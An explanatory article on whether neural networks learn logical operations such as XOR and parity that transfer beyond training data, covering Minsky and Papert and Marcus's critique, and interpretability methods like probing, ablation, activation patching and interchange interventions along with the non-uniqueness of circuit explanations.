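# Whether neural networks learn logical operations that transfer beyond their training distribution

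## What counts as learning a logical operation that transfers?

A logical operation is a rule that maps one or more truth values to a single truth value. NOT turns true into false and false into true, AND gives true only when both inputs are true, and XOR ("exclusive or") gives true when exactly one input is true. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A network trained on examples of XOR may follow the rule on every input, or may match it only on inputs that resemble the examples. A shortcut is a computation that gives right answers on the training distribution (the range of inputs the examples are drawn from, and how often each occurs) without following the intended rule.

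A network can score perfectly on its training examples whether or not it has learned a logical operation that transfers. Researchers therefore test networks on inputs that differ from those examples in controlled ways and examine the networks' internal computations. Logical operations suit this work because researchers can work out the correct answer for every possible input.

### Truth tables and gates

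A truth table lists an operation's output for every combination of inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A truth table for n binary inputs has 2ⁿ rows. Ten inputs make 1,024 rows and thirty make more than a billion, so a training set covers only part of the table for all but the smallest operations.

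The basic component of a network is a unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). One such unit computes AND on inputs of 0 and 1:

AND = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

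The sum x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1 or 2, so the unit outputs 0, 0 or 1. NOT is even simpler, since it is 1 − x.

XOR is harder. For a single ReLU unit to output 1 on the inputs 0,1 and 1,0, each weight plus the bias must equal 1. To output 0 on 0,0, the bias must be zero or negative. Both weights are then at least 1, and on 1,1 the unit outputs at least 2 where XOR requires 0. A purely linear model does no better. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, shows that the best linear fit to the four rows is a constant 0.5. The chapter's remedy is a hidden layer, a row of units between input and output, with two ReLU units in it:

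XOR = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The textbook sets these weights by hand, but training usually finds weights by gradient descent. It starts from random weights, measures the error on the examples, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Herberg (2023) explains in *Lecture Notes* that the starting weights must differ from one another, because if all the units of a layer start out equal, they receive equal updates and never come to compute different things. *Deep Feedforward Networks* adds that several sets of weights solve XOR equally well, that the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches, and that the weights it finds are rarely whole numbers like those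 above.

### The same gate on a different format

Parity extends XOR to many bits. It is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise. The XOR network is correct on every pair of bits, but this does not guarantee that it computes parity correctly on three. If we feed it the sum of three bits, s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, its output, ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), is correct for seven of the eight possible inputs. For 1,1,1 it outputs 3 − 4 = −1, but the parity is 1.

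Adding a third unit, 2 ReLU(s − 2), corrects the output for three ones to 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, but the enlarged network fails on four ones, where it outputs 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 and parity requires 0. More units can be added with alternating signs, which agrees with the general result in *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) that k ReLU units suffice for parity on k variables. Each network in this series is correct for inputs with up to as many ones as it has units, but fails when there is one more.

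The other way to handle three bits is to use the two-bit network twice, first on x₁ and x₂ and then on the result and x₃. For 1,1,1 that gives 1 XOR 1 = 0 and then 0 XOR 1 = 1, which is correct. The chain works at any length if something applies the network once more for each additional bit and the intermediate values stay accurate. The ReLU version of XOR does not round its output to 0 or 1, so small errors in trained weights can build up along a long chain.

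Formats can differ in their input values as well as their length. XOR has another two-unit solution, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which equals |x₁ − x₂|. It has the same truth table as the textbook network on inputs of 0 and 1, but when both inputs are 2, it outputs 0 and the textbook network outputs 4 − 6 = −2. Only the absolute-difference network also detects whether any two numbers differ, and no test on the four rows of the truth table could distinguish the two networks.

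Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Activation Functions*, make a similar point about AND. A linear unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and outputs "true" when the result is positive is right on all inputs of 0 and 1. If the inputs can be any numbers, with positive values standing for true, the pair 3 and −1 gives 0.5, so the unit outputs "true" although one input is false. They also found that a network can fail even on the task it was trained on. A small ReLU network, with hidden layers of four and two units, reached 60% accuracy on the parity of four inputs, where guessing gets about half. A wider or deeper network did better.

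### Five kinds of new input

"New input" covers several different tests, and success on one of them need not bring success on the others.

| Kind of new input | Training contains | The test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing truth-table entries | 0 XOR 0, 0 XOR 1, 1 XOR 0 | 1 XOR 1 |
| Unseen combinations of operators | NOT p; p AND q | NOT (p AND q) |
| Unseen symbols | formulas about p and q | the same formulas about r and s |
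| Longer inputs | parity of up to 20 bits | parity of 40 bits |
| Deeper nesting | up to two levels of brackets | five levels of brackets |

If m rows of a truth table are missing from the training data, 2ᵐ different operations fit the rest. OR and XOR agree on the three rows in the table's example and differ only on 1,1, so a network that outputs 1 there is consistent with its training data. Which operation a network learns depends on its architecture and training procedure, and a researcher who calls one answer right is judging which rule is the natural one. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, assume that the operation depends on only a few of the input bits at a time. Under that assumption and some conditions on the data, they can bound the error on the unseen rows.

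Testing on combinations and symbols raises a different difficulty because the test items may share parts with the training items. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, argue that any overlap in vocabulary could let a network memorise parts of the training set and score well with a local approximation. They therefore test only on symbols absent from training.

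Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any in training. It is easily confused with success on deeper nesting, since deeper formulas are usually longer too. A long row of bits joined by AND requires no intermediate results, because a single unit can add the bits and compare the sum with the number of bits. In a nested formula such as NOT (p AND NOT (q AND r)), each level needs the result of the level inside it, so extra depth adds sequential steps. An experiment that makes formulas both longer and deeper at the same time cannot show which change caused a failure.

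### Right outputs and reusable parts

Suppose a network gives the right parity for every string of ten bits. It might apply one XOR unit nine times. It might use ten ReLU units with alternating signs, as in the series above. Or it might have a separate detector for each of the 512 strings with an odd number of ones, since a single ReLU unit can respond to exactly one string and output 0 for the rest. These networks have the same truth table, but only the chain of XOR units contains a part that could be reused for an eleventh bit.

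Showing that a network's outputs are correct doesn't show that one reusable internal unit produces them. Researchers can establish correctness by testing outputs, for any set of inputs small enough to check in full. To establish that a reusable unit produces those outputs, they need evidence from inside the network, for example from switching off a suspected unit and seeing which answers change.

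A network can contain readable, exact logic gates and still give wrong answers on inputs it wasn't trained on. Ghoukasian and Kratsios wrote a training algorithm that infers a formula of AND, OR and XOR from part of a truth table, then translates it into a ReLU network. The translation ensures that small groups of units compute those gates exactly, but the formula can still be wrong about rows the algorithm never saw. In their experiments, these networks performed better than conventionally trained ones in several settings, many of them with little data, and worse in others.

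### Minsky and Papert, Marcus, and the replies

The difficulty with XOR became well known through Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that a single-layer network can separate two classes of inputs only if a flat boundary divides them. In the plane that boundary is a straight line, and no straight line separates 0,1 and 1,0 from 0,0 and 1,1. Minsky and Papert's proofs concerned single-layer networks. According to the course notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, they knew that several layers could overcome many of the limits but doubted that anyone could train such networks, while many readers concluded simply that neural networks cannot compute XOR.

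Three decades later, the psychologist Gary Marcus granted in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that networks with hidden layers can represent the rules in question, but denied that they can learn them from partial examples. His central notion is the training space, the set of all inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. If every training string ends in 0, a string that ends in 1 lies outside this space.

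In Marcus's main demonstration, a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs had to copy a ten-digit binary string. It learned the task when trained on all 1,024 strings. When it was trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it copied the other digits of an odd number but put 0 at the end instead of 1. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. When Marcus informally asked people about a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

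This happens because gradient descent changes a connection's weight in proportion to the activity of the unit the connection comes from, so an input that is always 0 leaves its weights where they started. The weights that feed an output unit change according to that unit's own error. Training the other nine outputs to copy their inputs therefore doesn't teach the tenth to copy, since its target was always 0.

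Some training on another task does not help the neglected unit. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a network with an extra input that signals whether to copy or invert a four-digit string. The network learned to invert all 16 strings, but to copy only those in which one particular digit was 0. It still failed to copy 1111.

Marcus's complaint was that people generalise differently from the network. He did not call its answer an error, since ending every output in 0 fits the even numbers perfectly. He also limited the argument to rules such as copying, where every new input has a new output, and left open what happens with questions such as whether a number is odd or even. AND, XOR and parity have only two possible outputs, which training can easily cover, so only the part of the argument about inputs applies to them in full. Whatever the operation, a bit that was always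 0 in training has untrained weights. As an exception, Marcus noted that a network that receives a number through a single input unit, instead of digit by digit, can copy any number once its one weight equals 1.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, responded by changing how the network was connected. They used a five-digit binary version of the copying task, training on the 16 even numbers and testing on the 16 odd ones. A network with independent connections from every input to every output scored 100% in training and 12% on the test. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every digit position, scored 100% on both. The independent network could have computed anything the convolutional one computes, so the convolutional network did better because its design ruled out other solutions. This refutes the general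 claim that networks need shared features to generalise. But the designers built in the assumption that all positions work alike, and Marcus had allowed that his argument might not apply to an architecture with suitable built-in machinery.

Geiger and colleagues changed the inputs instead. They agree with Marcus that networks don't generalise to new symbols when each symbol has its own input unit, because a new symbol uses untrained weights. Their networks receive each symbol as a list of random numbers, so every symbol activates every input unit. The task is to judge whether two symbols are the same, which for single bits is the negation of XOR. A hidden layer can solve it with the absolute-difference trick, which adds up |aᵢ − bᵢ| over all positions i of the two lists; the total is 0 only if the lists are identical. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*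 (2019), by Kopparti and Weyde, proposes building units that compute |x − y| into the network, but Geiger and colleagues found that networks could learn the task through ordinary training without such units. With ten numbers per symbol and 100 hidden units, their best configuration reached nearly perfect accuracy on new symbols after more than 1,000 examples.

That result counters the claim that networks need built-in symbolic machinery to learn sameness. It doesn't contradict Marcus's arithmetic, because the new symbols were random lists of the same kind as the old ones, and training had already activated every input unit. Geiger and colleagues also took a network trained only on simple sameness and used it as a component in a harder task, judging whether two pairs stand in the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). It worked without further training. The learned operation therefore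 transferred to a new task, although its reuse was set up by the researchers rather than learned in training.

### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, combine both remedies. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, bits or operators. It represents each token as a list of numbers adjusted during training, much like the lists Geiger and colleagues used, and applies the same weights at every position, as Mitchell and Bowers's convolutional network does.

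Each position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to this list, and later layers read from it. A typical layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward block. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and adds a weighted average of what they hold. The feedforward block then works on each position separately, using a hidden layer of units much like the gates above. To compute x₁ XOR x₂ in a feedforward block, a transformer must first use attention to bring both bits to the same position. The number of layers limits how many such steps it can perform in sequence in a single pass, which matters for nested formulas.

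Attention by itself is largely insensitive to token order, so designers add a positional encoding, which represents each token's position. This brings back a version of Marcus's problem. In one common design, every position has its own learned list of numbers. If no training sequence is longer than 20 tokens, the list for position 21 keeps its random starting values. Other designs calculate the encoding from a formula or from the distance between tokens, so position 21 has a well-defined encoding, but training has not adjusted the rest of the network to it.

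## How are logical units found inside a network, and is the answer unique?

Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability test whether a network contains a reusable logic gate by recording its units' values and then altering them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches. A researcher can take the network apart and work out what each part does, or start from a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Both approaches rely on the same few experiments, which are easiest to follow on the textbook XOR network from the previous section.

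The network's hidden units are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), a is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and b is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The output is a − 2b, and any output above 0.5 counts as true.

When the inputs are bits, a is positive exactly when x₁ OR x₂ is true, and b is positive exactly when x₁ AND x₂ is true. The natural reading is that the network computes "OR but not AND". Someone who had not chosen the weights would need evidence for that reading and need to know whether other readings fit equally well.

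### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the hidden values, and trains the probe to predict, for instance, whether both bits were 1. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the hidden values with a threshold.

A linear probe can read AND from this hidden layer by checking whether b exceeds 0.5. It can also read XOR, which no linear probe can read from the raw bits, so the hidden layer has already done part of the XOR computation. A probe's failure can also show what information the network has discarded. The inputs 0,1 and 1,0 produce identical hidden values, so no probe of any kind can recover x₁ from them.

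A linear probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The hidden layer has only three distinct states, and they do not lie on one line, so the probe can divide them in all eight possible ways. It can decode NAND ("not both") or "the bits are equal" as easily as AND. A more powerful probe with its own hidden layer could compute XOR from the raw bits by itself, so its accuracy would not be evidence about the network.

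A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a third hidden unit copies x₁ but has no outgoing connections. A probe can now recover x₁ perfectly, but the unit doesn't affect any output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that encodes whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but also has no outgoing connections. Sharkey and colleagues describe the general limitation that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

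### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a network to test whether the network uses it. Setting b to 0 for every input leaves the output equal to a, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows. The network now computes OR, so its only error on XOR is at 1,1. This is good evidence that b supplies the correction that turns OR into XOR.

The result depends on what replaces the missing value. Setting a to 0 makes every answer false, which is wrong on two rows. Setting a to its average over the four inputs, which is 1, gives outputs of 1, 1, 1 and −1, which is NAND and is wrong only on 0,0. Reporting only the first result would make a seem more important than reporting only the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most units. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for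 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both replacements can push a network into states far from those it normally reaches.

Zeroing a unit can also break an answer when the unit carries no information about the input. For example, a unit that always outputs 1 might supply a constant that the output needs, so removing it would cause errors. Yavuz (2026) reports a similar case in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Twelve neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B appeared to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them had removed a steady background signal rather than knowledge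 of a particular capital.

The opposite error arises when a network has redundant units. If the XOR network had an exact copy of b, also with weight −2, its output on 1,1 would fall from 0 to −2, which still counts as false, and the other rows would not change. Removing either copy would then leave all four answers right, while removing both would turn the network into OR. A researcher who tested units one at a time would therefore conclude that neither copy mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components of this kind in language models, where they usually compensate only partially, so removing the main component has a smaller but still visible effect.

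### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a value with one that the network itself produced on another input. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input and save the hidden values.
2. Run it on a base input, but overwrite one chosen value with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with that of the normal base run.

Take 0,1 as the base, for which the correct answer is true.

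| Source | Output after copying only a | Output after copying only b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0: the answer flips to false | 1: no change |
| 1, 1 | 2: still true | −1: the answer flips to false |

Only a seems to matter when the source is 0,0, and only b when it is 1,1. Neither result is wrong, because patching locates the parts that carry the difference between two chosen inputs, and the two sources differ from the base in different ways. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can locate the parts that process the landmark, but not the parts that detect that the sentence is in English, since both sentences are.

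The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a component computes A AND B, where A and B are both true on a normal ("clean") input and both false on an altered ("corrupted") one. Copying the corrupted value of either A or B into the clean run breaks the answer. This direction, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether a part is necessary. The reverse, denoising, tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still false. With an OR gate, restoring either input is enough, but corrupting only one does nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss some of a gate's inputs.

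Patching also creates unnatural states. For example, copying b from the run on 1,1 into the run on 0,1 gives a = 1 and b = 1, which none of the four inputs produces. This causes no problem in the XOR network because its output is a simple weighted sum. In a deep network, later layers may respond to such a combination in ways unrelated to how the network normally works.

### Interchange interventions

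An interchange intervention combines patching with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. The researcher writes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, assigns each variable to a place in the network, and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. For the XOR network, the algorithm could compute P = x₁ OR x₂ and Q = x₁ AND x₂, then output P AND NOT Q, with P assigned to a and Q to b.

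With base 0,1 and source 1,1, swapping Q gives the algorithm P = 1 and Q = 1, so its output is false. Swapping b in the network gives 1 − 2 = −1, also false, so the two agree. The score over many such swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (base–source pairs on which the swapped network and the swapped algorithm agree) ÷ (all pairs tested)

Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 pairs. The algorithm scores 16 out of 16 both for Q at b and for P at a.

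Another algorithm for XOR is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁). Assigning its first bracket to either a or b gives a match on 10 of the 16 swaps. The absolute-difference network of the previous section, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), matches this algorithm on all 16 swaps at either of its units. It cannot match the first algorithm, because its hidden values are the same for 0,0 and 1,1 and so cannot represent AND. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish two networks that have the same truth table.

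### Patches that create the effect they measure

In larger networks, information is usually spread across many units, so researchers look for a direction, a weighted combination of units, and swap only the part of the activity that lies along it. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction whose swap makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts. Because the search optimizes for this behavior, it can find a direction that produces it through a pathway the network does not normally use.

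Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units that copies a number x to its output. Suppose x is an XOR bit. The first unit holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. The third holds x and passes it to the output, so it alone normally determines the result. Now suppose a researcher takes a base with x = 0 and a source with x = 1, and swaps along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The swap spreads the first unit's difference of 1 over both units, so each becomes 0.5. The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as if x itself had been swapped, although the third unit is still 0.

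Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it had to complete sentences with a name. In one example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The right completion is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Swapping a learned direction in one feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the entire layer, which includes that direction, did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same removal reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only slightly, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

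In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the translation between them can be any reversible function. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with the two names, even though the models could not perform the task.

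Restricting the translation to linear functions blocks that proof, but *Parasite Features* shows it doesn't remove the problem. One of its cases is the logical variable for whether adding two two-digit numbers requires carrying a one. Using a slightly extended linear search, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a place in the language model Llama 3.1 8B where a swap changed the tens digit as a carry should. Deleting that part of the activity lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The search had apparently combined a direction that merely registers the carry with an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. The researchers caution that networks can compensate for deletions, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

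Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no learning, so its effect cannot be an artifact of learning. On a movie-review task, one learned direction moved a model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they changed only the search objective, so it came largely from the method. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction represents the variable.

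### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of a network pass the field's own tests. They used networks small enough to try every possibility and followed two strategies.

The first strategy looks for a circuit and then interprets it. A circuit here is a subset of the network's units and connections that still leads from the inputs to the output. The researcher deletes everything else, runs what remains, and measures the circuit error:

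circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree) ÷ (all inputs tested)

In the textbook XOR network, a circuit that keeps only unit *a* computes OR and has an error of 0.25 (a perfect circuit has an error of 0). To interpret a perfect circuit, the researcher then assigns a logic gate to each unit by choosing a threshold that divides the unit's values into 0 and 1, and checks that the gate is consistent with the labels already given to the units that feed it.

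The second strategy starts from an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, built from AND, OR and NOT with up to three levels of nesting. They tried mapping a formula's intermediate variables to different groups of units and accepted a mapping if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1. They counted only minimal mappings, which excluded perfect mappings nested inside one another.

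### How many explanations fit

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR perfectly. It contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid gate interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tested only two formulas on this network. Both fitted, with a combined 159 perfect minimal mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

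They then trained many networks on single two-input gates and varied the width of the hidden layers.

| Median number of explanations | Hidden layers of 2 units | Hidden layers of 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits to save computation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

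When networks with three units per hidden layer were trained to compute several gates at once, they had fewer explanations as the number of gates rose to four. The number did not change significantly between four and six gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected the decrease because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. Wider networks had more explanations, which is consistent with this reasoning.

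Other changes to training did not make the explanation unique. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Some untrained networks computed a gate by chance, and even these had several explanations. Enumerating every explanation is impossible in a large network, but the last layers of a network bigger than these, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

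### Which explanations really disagree

Some of these explanations differ only in notation. Méloux and colleagues give detailed results for a second XOR network, which four of the 56 formulas fit. One is NOT(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₂), and another is NOT((x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT(x₁ OR x₂)). By De Morgan's laws, which turn a negated OR into an AND of negations, the two are equivalent step by step. They place the same distinctions in the same units and predict the same result for every swap. The other two formulas form a similar pair. The network therefore had two substantively different algorithms, one of which checks the OR condition twice, and each had several possible locations.

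Other explanations differ only under intervention. In the textbook network, P again labels a and Q labels b. On the four inputs, P and Q are 0,0, then 1,0 twice, then 1,1. Both "P AND NOT Q" and "P XOR Q" match the output gate in these cases. They differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which never happens in normal operation because two bits can't both be 1 unless at least one is. Copying b's value from the run on 1,1 into the run on 0,0 produces this case. The output is −2, which is false, so "P AND NOT Q" is right and "P XOR Q" scores only 15 out of 16.

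The same ambiguity appears in Méloux and colleagues' list. One circuit in their second network has 24 interpretations, and the first two agree on every hidden unit but assign different gates to the output. The two gates give different outputs only when both units in the second hidden layer are 0, and no input produces that state. A researcher who forced that state could reject at least one of the two interpretations.

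Differences on new inputs matter most for transfer. In the XOR network with a spare copy of b, a circuit made of a and one copy has a circuit error of 0 on the truth table. But on the input 1, 0.3, this circuit outputs 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, which counts as true, while the full network outputs 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1, which counts as false. A circuit can thus match a network's output exactly on the inputs used to find it and predict the wrong answer elsewhere. Circuits that use one copy or the other always agree with each other, so choosing between them doesn't change any prediction about the output.

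### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues respond to their own finding by suggesting that a single explanation may be unnecessary if an explanation is meant to predict or control a network, since several may serve equally well. They note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. They also compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but yield the same predictions.

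The comparison holds for explanations that make the same predictions everywhere, but not for the circuit that fails on (1, 0.3). For anyone who wants to know whether a network will compute XOR correctly in a new setting, the pragmatic standard itself excludes explanations that mispredict the network's behaviour there.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would guarantee a unique explanation, since simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. A researcher could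 apply the third test to the XOR network by replacing b with an exact AND gate. The network would still give the same answers to all four XOR inputs, but only the fourth test would show what happens on other inputs.

### Do language models have unique circuits?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that their tiny networks differ greatly from language models. Studies published in 2026 found non-unique circuits in language models too, but reached different conclusions about how much non-uniqueness matters.

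*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. If a model's decision depends on a sum of many small contributions, there are so many possible subsets that some very different ones have nearly the same sum. These subsets give the same answer as long as the decision isn't close. Yavuz found something similar by experiment. He asked language models questions that take two steps, such as one about The Lion King whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". For each question he selected twelve neurons and patched all 4,096 subsets of them with values from a question about the first step alone. Patching a few neurons was often enough to switch the answer to the intermediate one. Among the questions where patching all twelve switched the answer this way, non-overlapping subsets could each switch it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for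 a second and 7 of 8 for a third.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that such differences can be superficial. They studied copying, in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by varying how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

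Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the inputs and reached a less reassuring conclusion. He searched GPT-2 Small for circuits for the task with the two names, using thousands of combinations of published settings, and turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread. Two settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Circuit size explained much of the disagreement, but 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still disagreed about the layers.

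Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the tokens, while Mahale changed the method and studied a different task in a single model, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that comparing two circuits' connections is a poor way to decide whether they compute the same thing, and that running each circuit on the other's inputs is a better test.

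Two further findings bear on whether a circuit could be a reusable logical unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks in five models and found that removing a task's own circuit hurt accuracy about as much as removing another task's. The circuits shared most of their components, so a drop in accuracy after removing a circuit did not show that it was specific to its task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models use different circuits for differently worded versions of one task. A model might therefore not use a circuit for AND found with one phrasing when given another.

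It is also unclear how well a circuit found in one network describes others. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at one point in training, and that even broad findings can depend on the random starting weights.

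## What do networks trained on fixed-size inputs compute?

Networks that take inputs of one fixed size are among the easiest to analyse, because researchers can follow each input's connections through the whole computation. Training does not favour methods that also work at other sizes, so a network trained only on 8-bit numbers may learn a method that works only for eight bits. Researchers have worked out in detail what several of these networks compute, and have found recognisable logic, but rarely the circuit an engineer would have designed.

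### Adding two 8-bit numbers

The textbook circuit for binary addition is a chain of full adders. A full adder handles one column of the sum. It takes one bit from each number, a and b, together with the carry c from the column before, and produces two bits:

sum bit = a XOR b XOR c

carry out = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

If a full adder's inputs a and b are 1 and c is 0, the sum bit is 0 and the carry is 1. Eight full adders in a row add two 8-bit numbers, and a ninth extends the circuit to nine bits, so the full adder is a reusable unit. However, the circuit needs a long sequence of steps, because in a sum like 11111111 + 00000001 the carry has to pass through every column.

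The blog post *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network trained to add binary numbers. It received sixteen inputs, with −1 standing for 0 and 1 for 1, and had to output the last eight bits of the sum. Three layers were enough, with 12, 10 and 8 neurons and 422 weights and biases in total. The author had expected the network to learn something like a chain of full adders, and thought it might need at least eight layers to pass the carries along.

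The first layer of this network adds the two numbers as quantities. Its weights roughly double with each more significant bit and are mostly the same for both numbers, so a neuron receives a scaled version of the numbers' sum. The author compares this to a digital-to-analog converter, which turns bits into a voltage.

One of the twelve neurons shows how this replaces the chain of carries. Its weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the three lowest bits of each number, and its bias is −0.25. The four highest bits have no effect on it. Its weights for the two fourth bits are about 1 and −1, so their contributions nearly cancel when the bits are equal. The neuron's total input is then half the sum of the two three-bit numbers, minus 3.75. This is positive exactly when the sum is 8 or more, which is when a carry enters the fourth column. A chain of full adders would need three steps to compute this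 carry.

Each first-layer neuron then passes its total through an unusual function that changes direction twice. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, by the same author, explains that he designed this function so that a single neuron could compute any two-input logical operation, including XOR. As the sum of the two numbers grows, the neurons' outputs rise and fall like waves. Binary digits also alternate at regular intervals. When we count upwards, the last digit changes at every step, the next at every second step, and the one after that at every fourth. The later layers can therefore turn a wave with the right period into an output bit by flattening its peaks and troughs to 1 and −1. They also add waves together to make ones that the first layer lacks.

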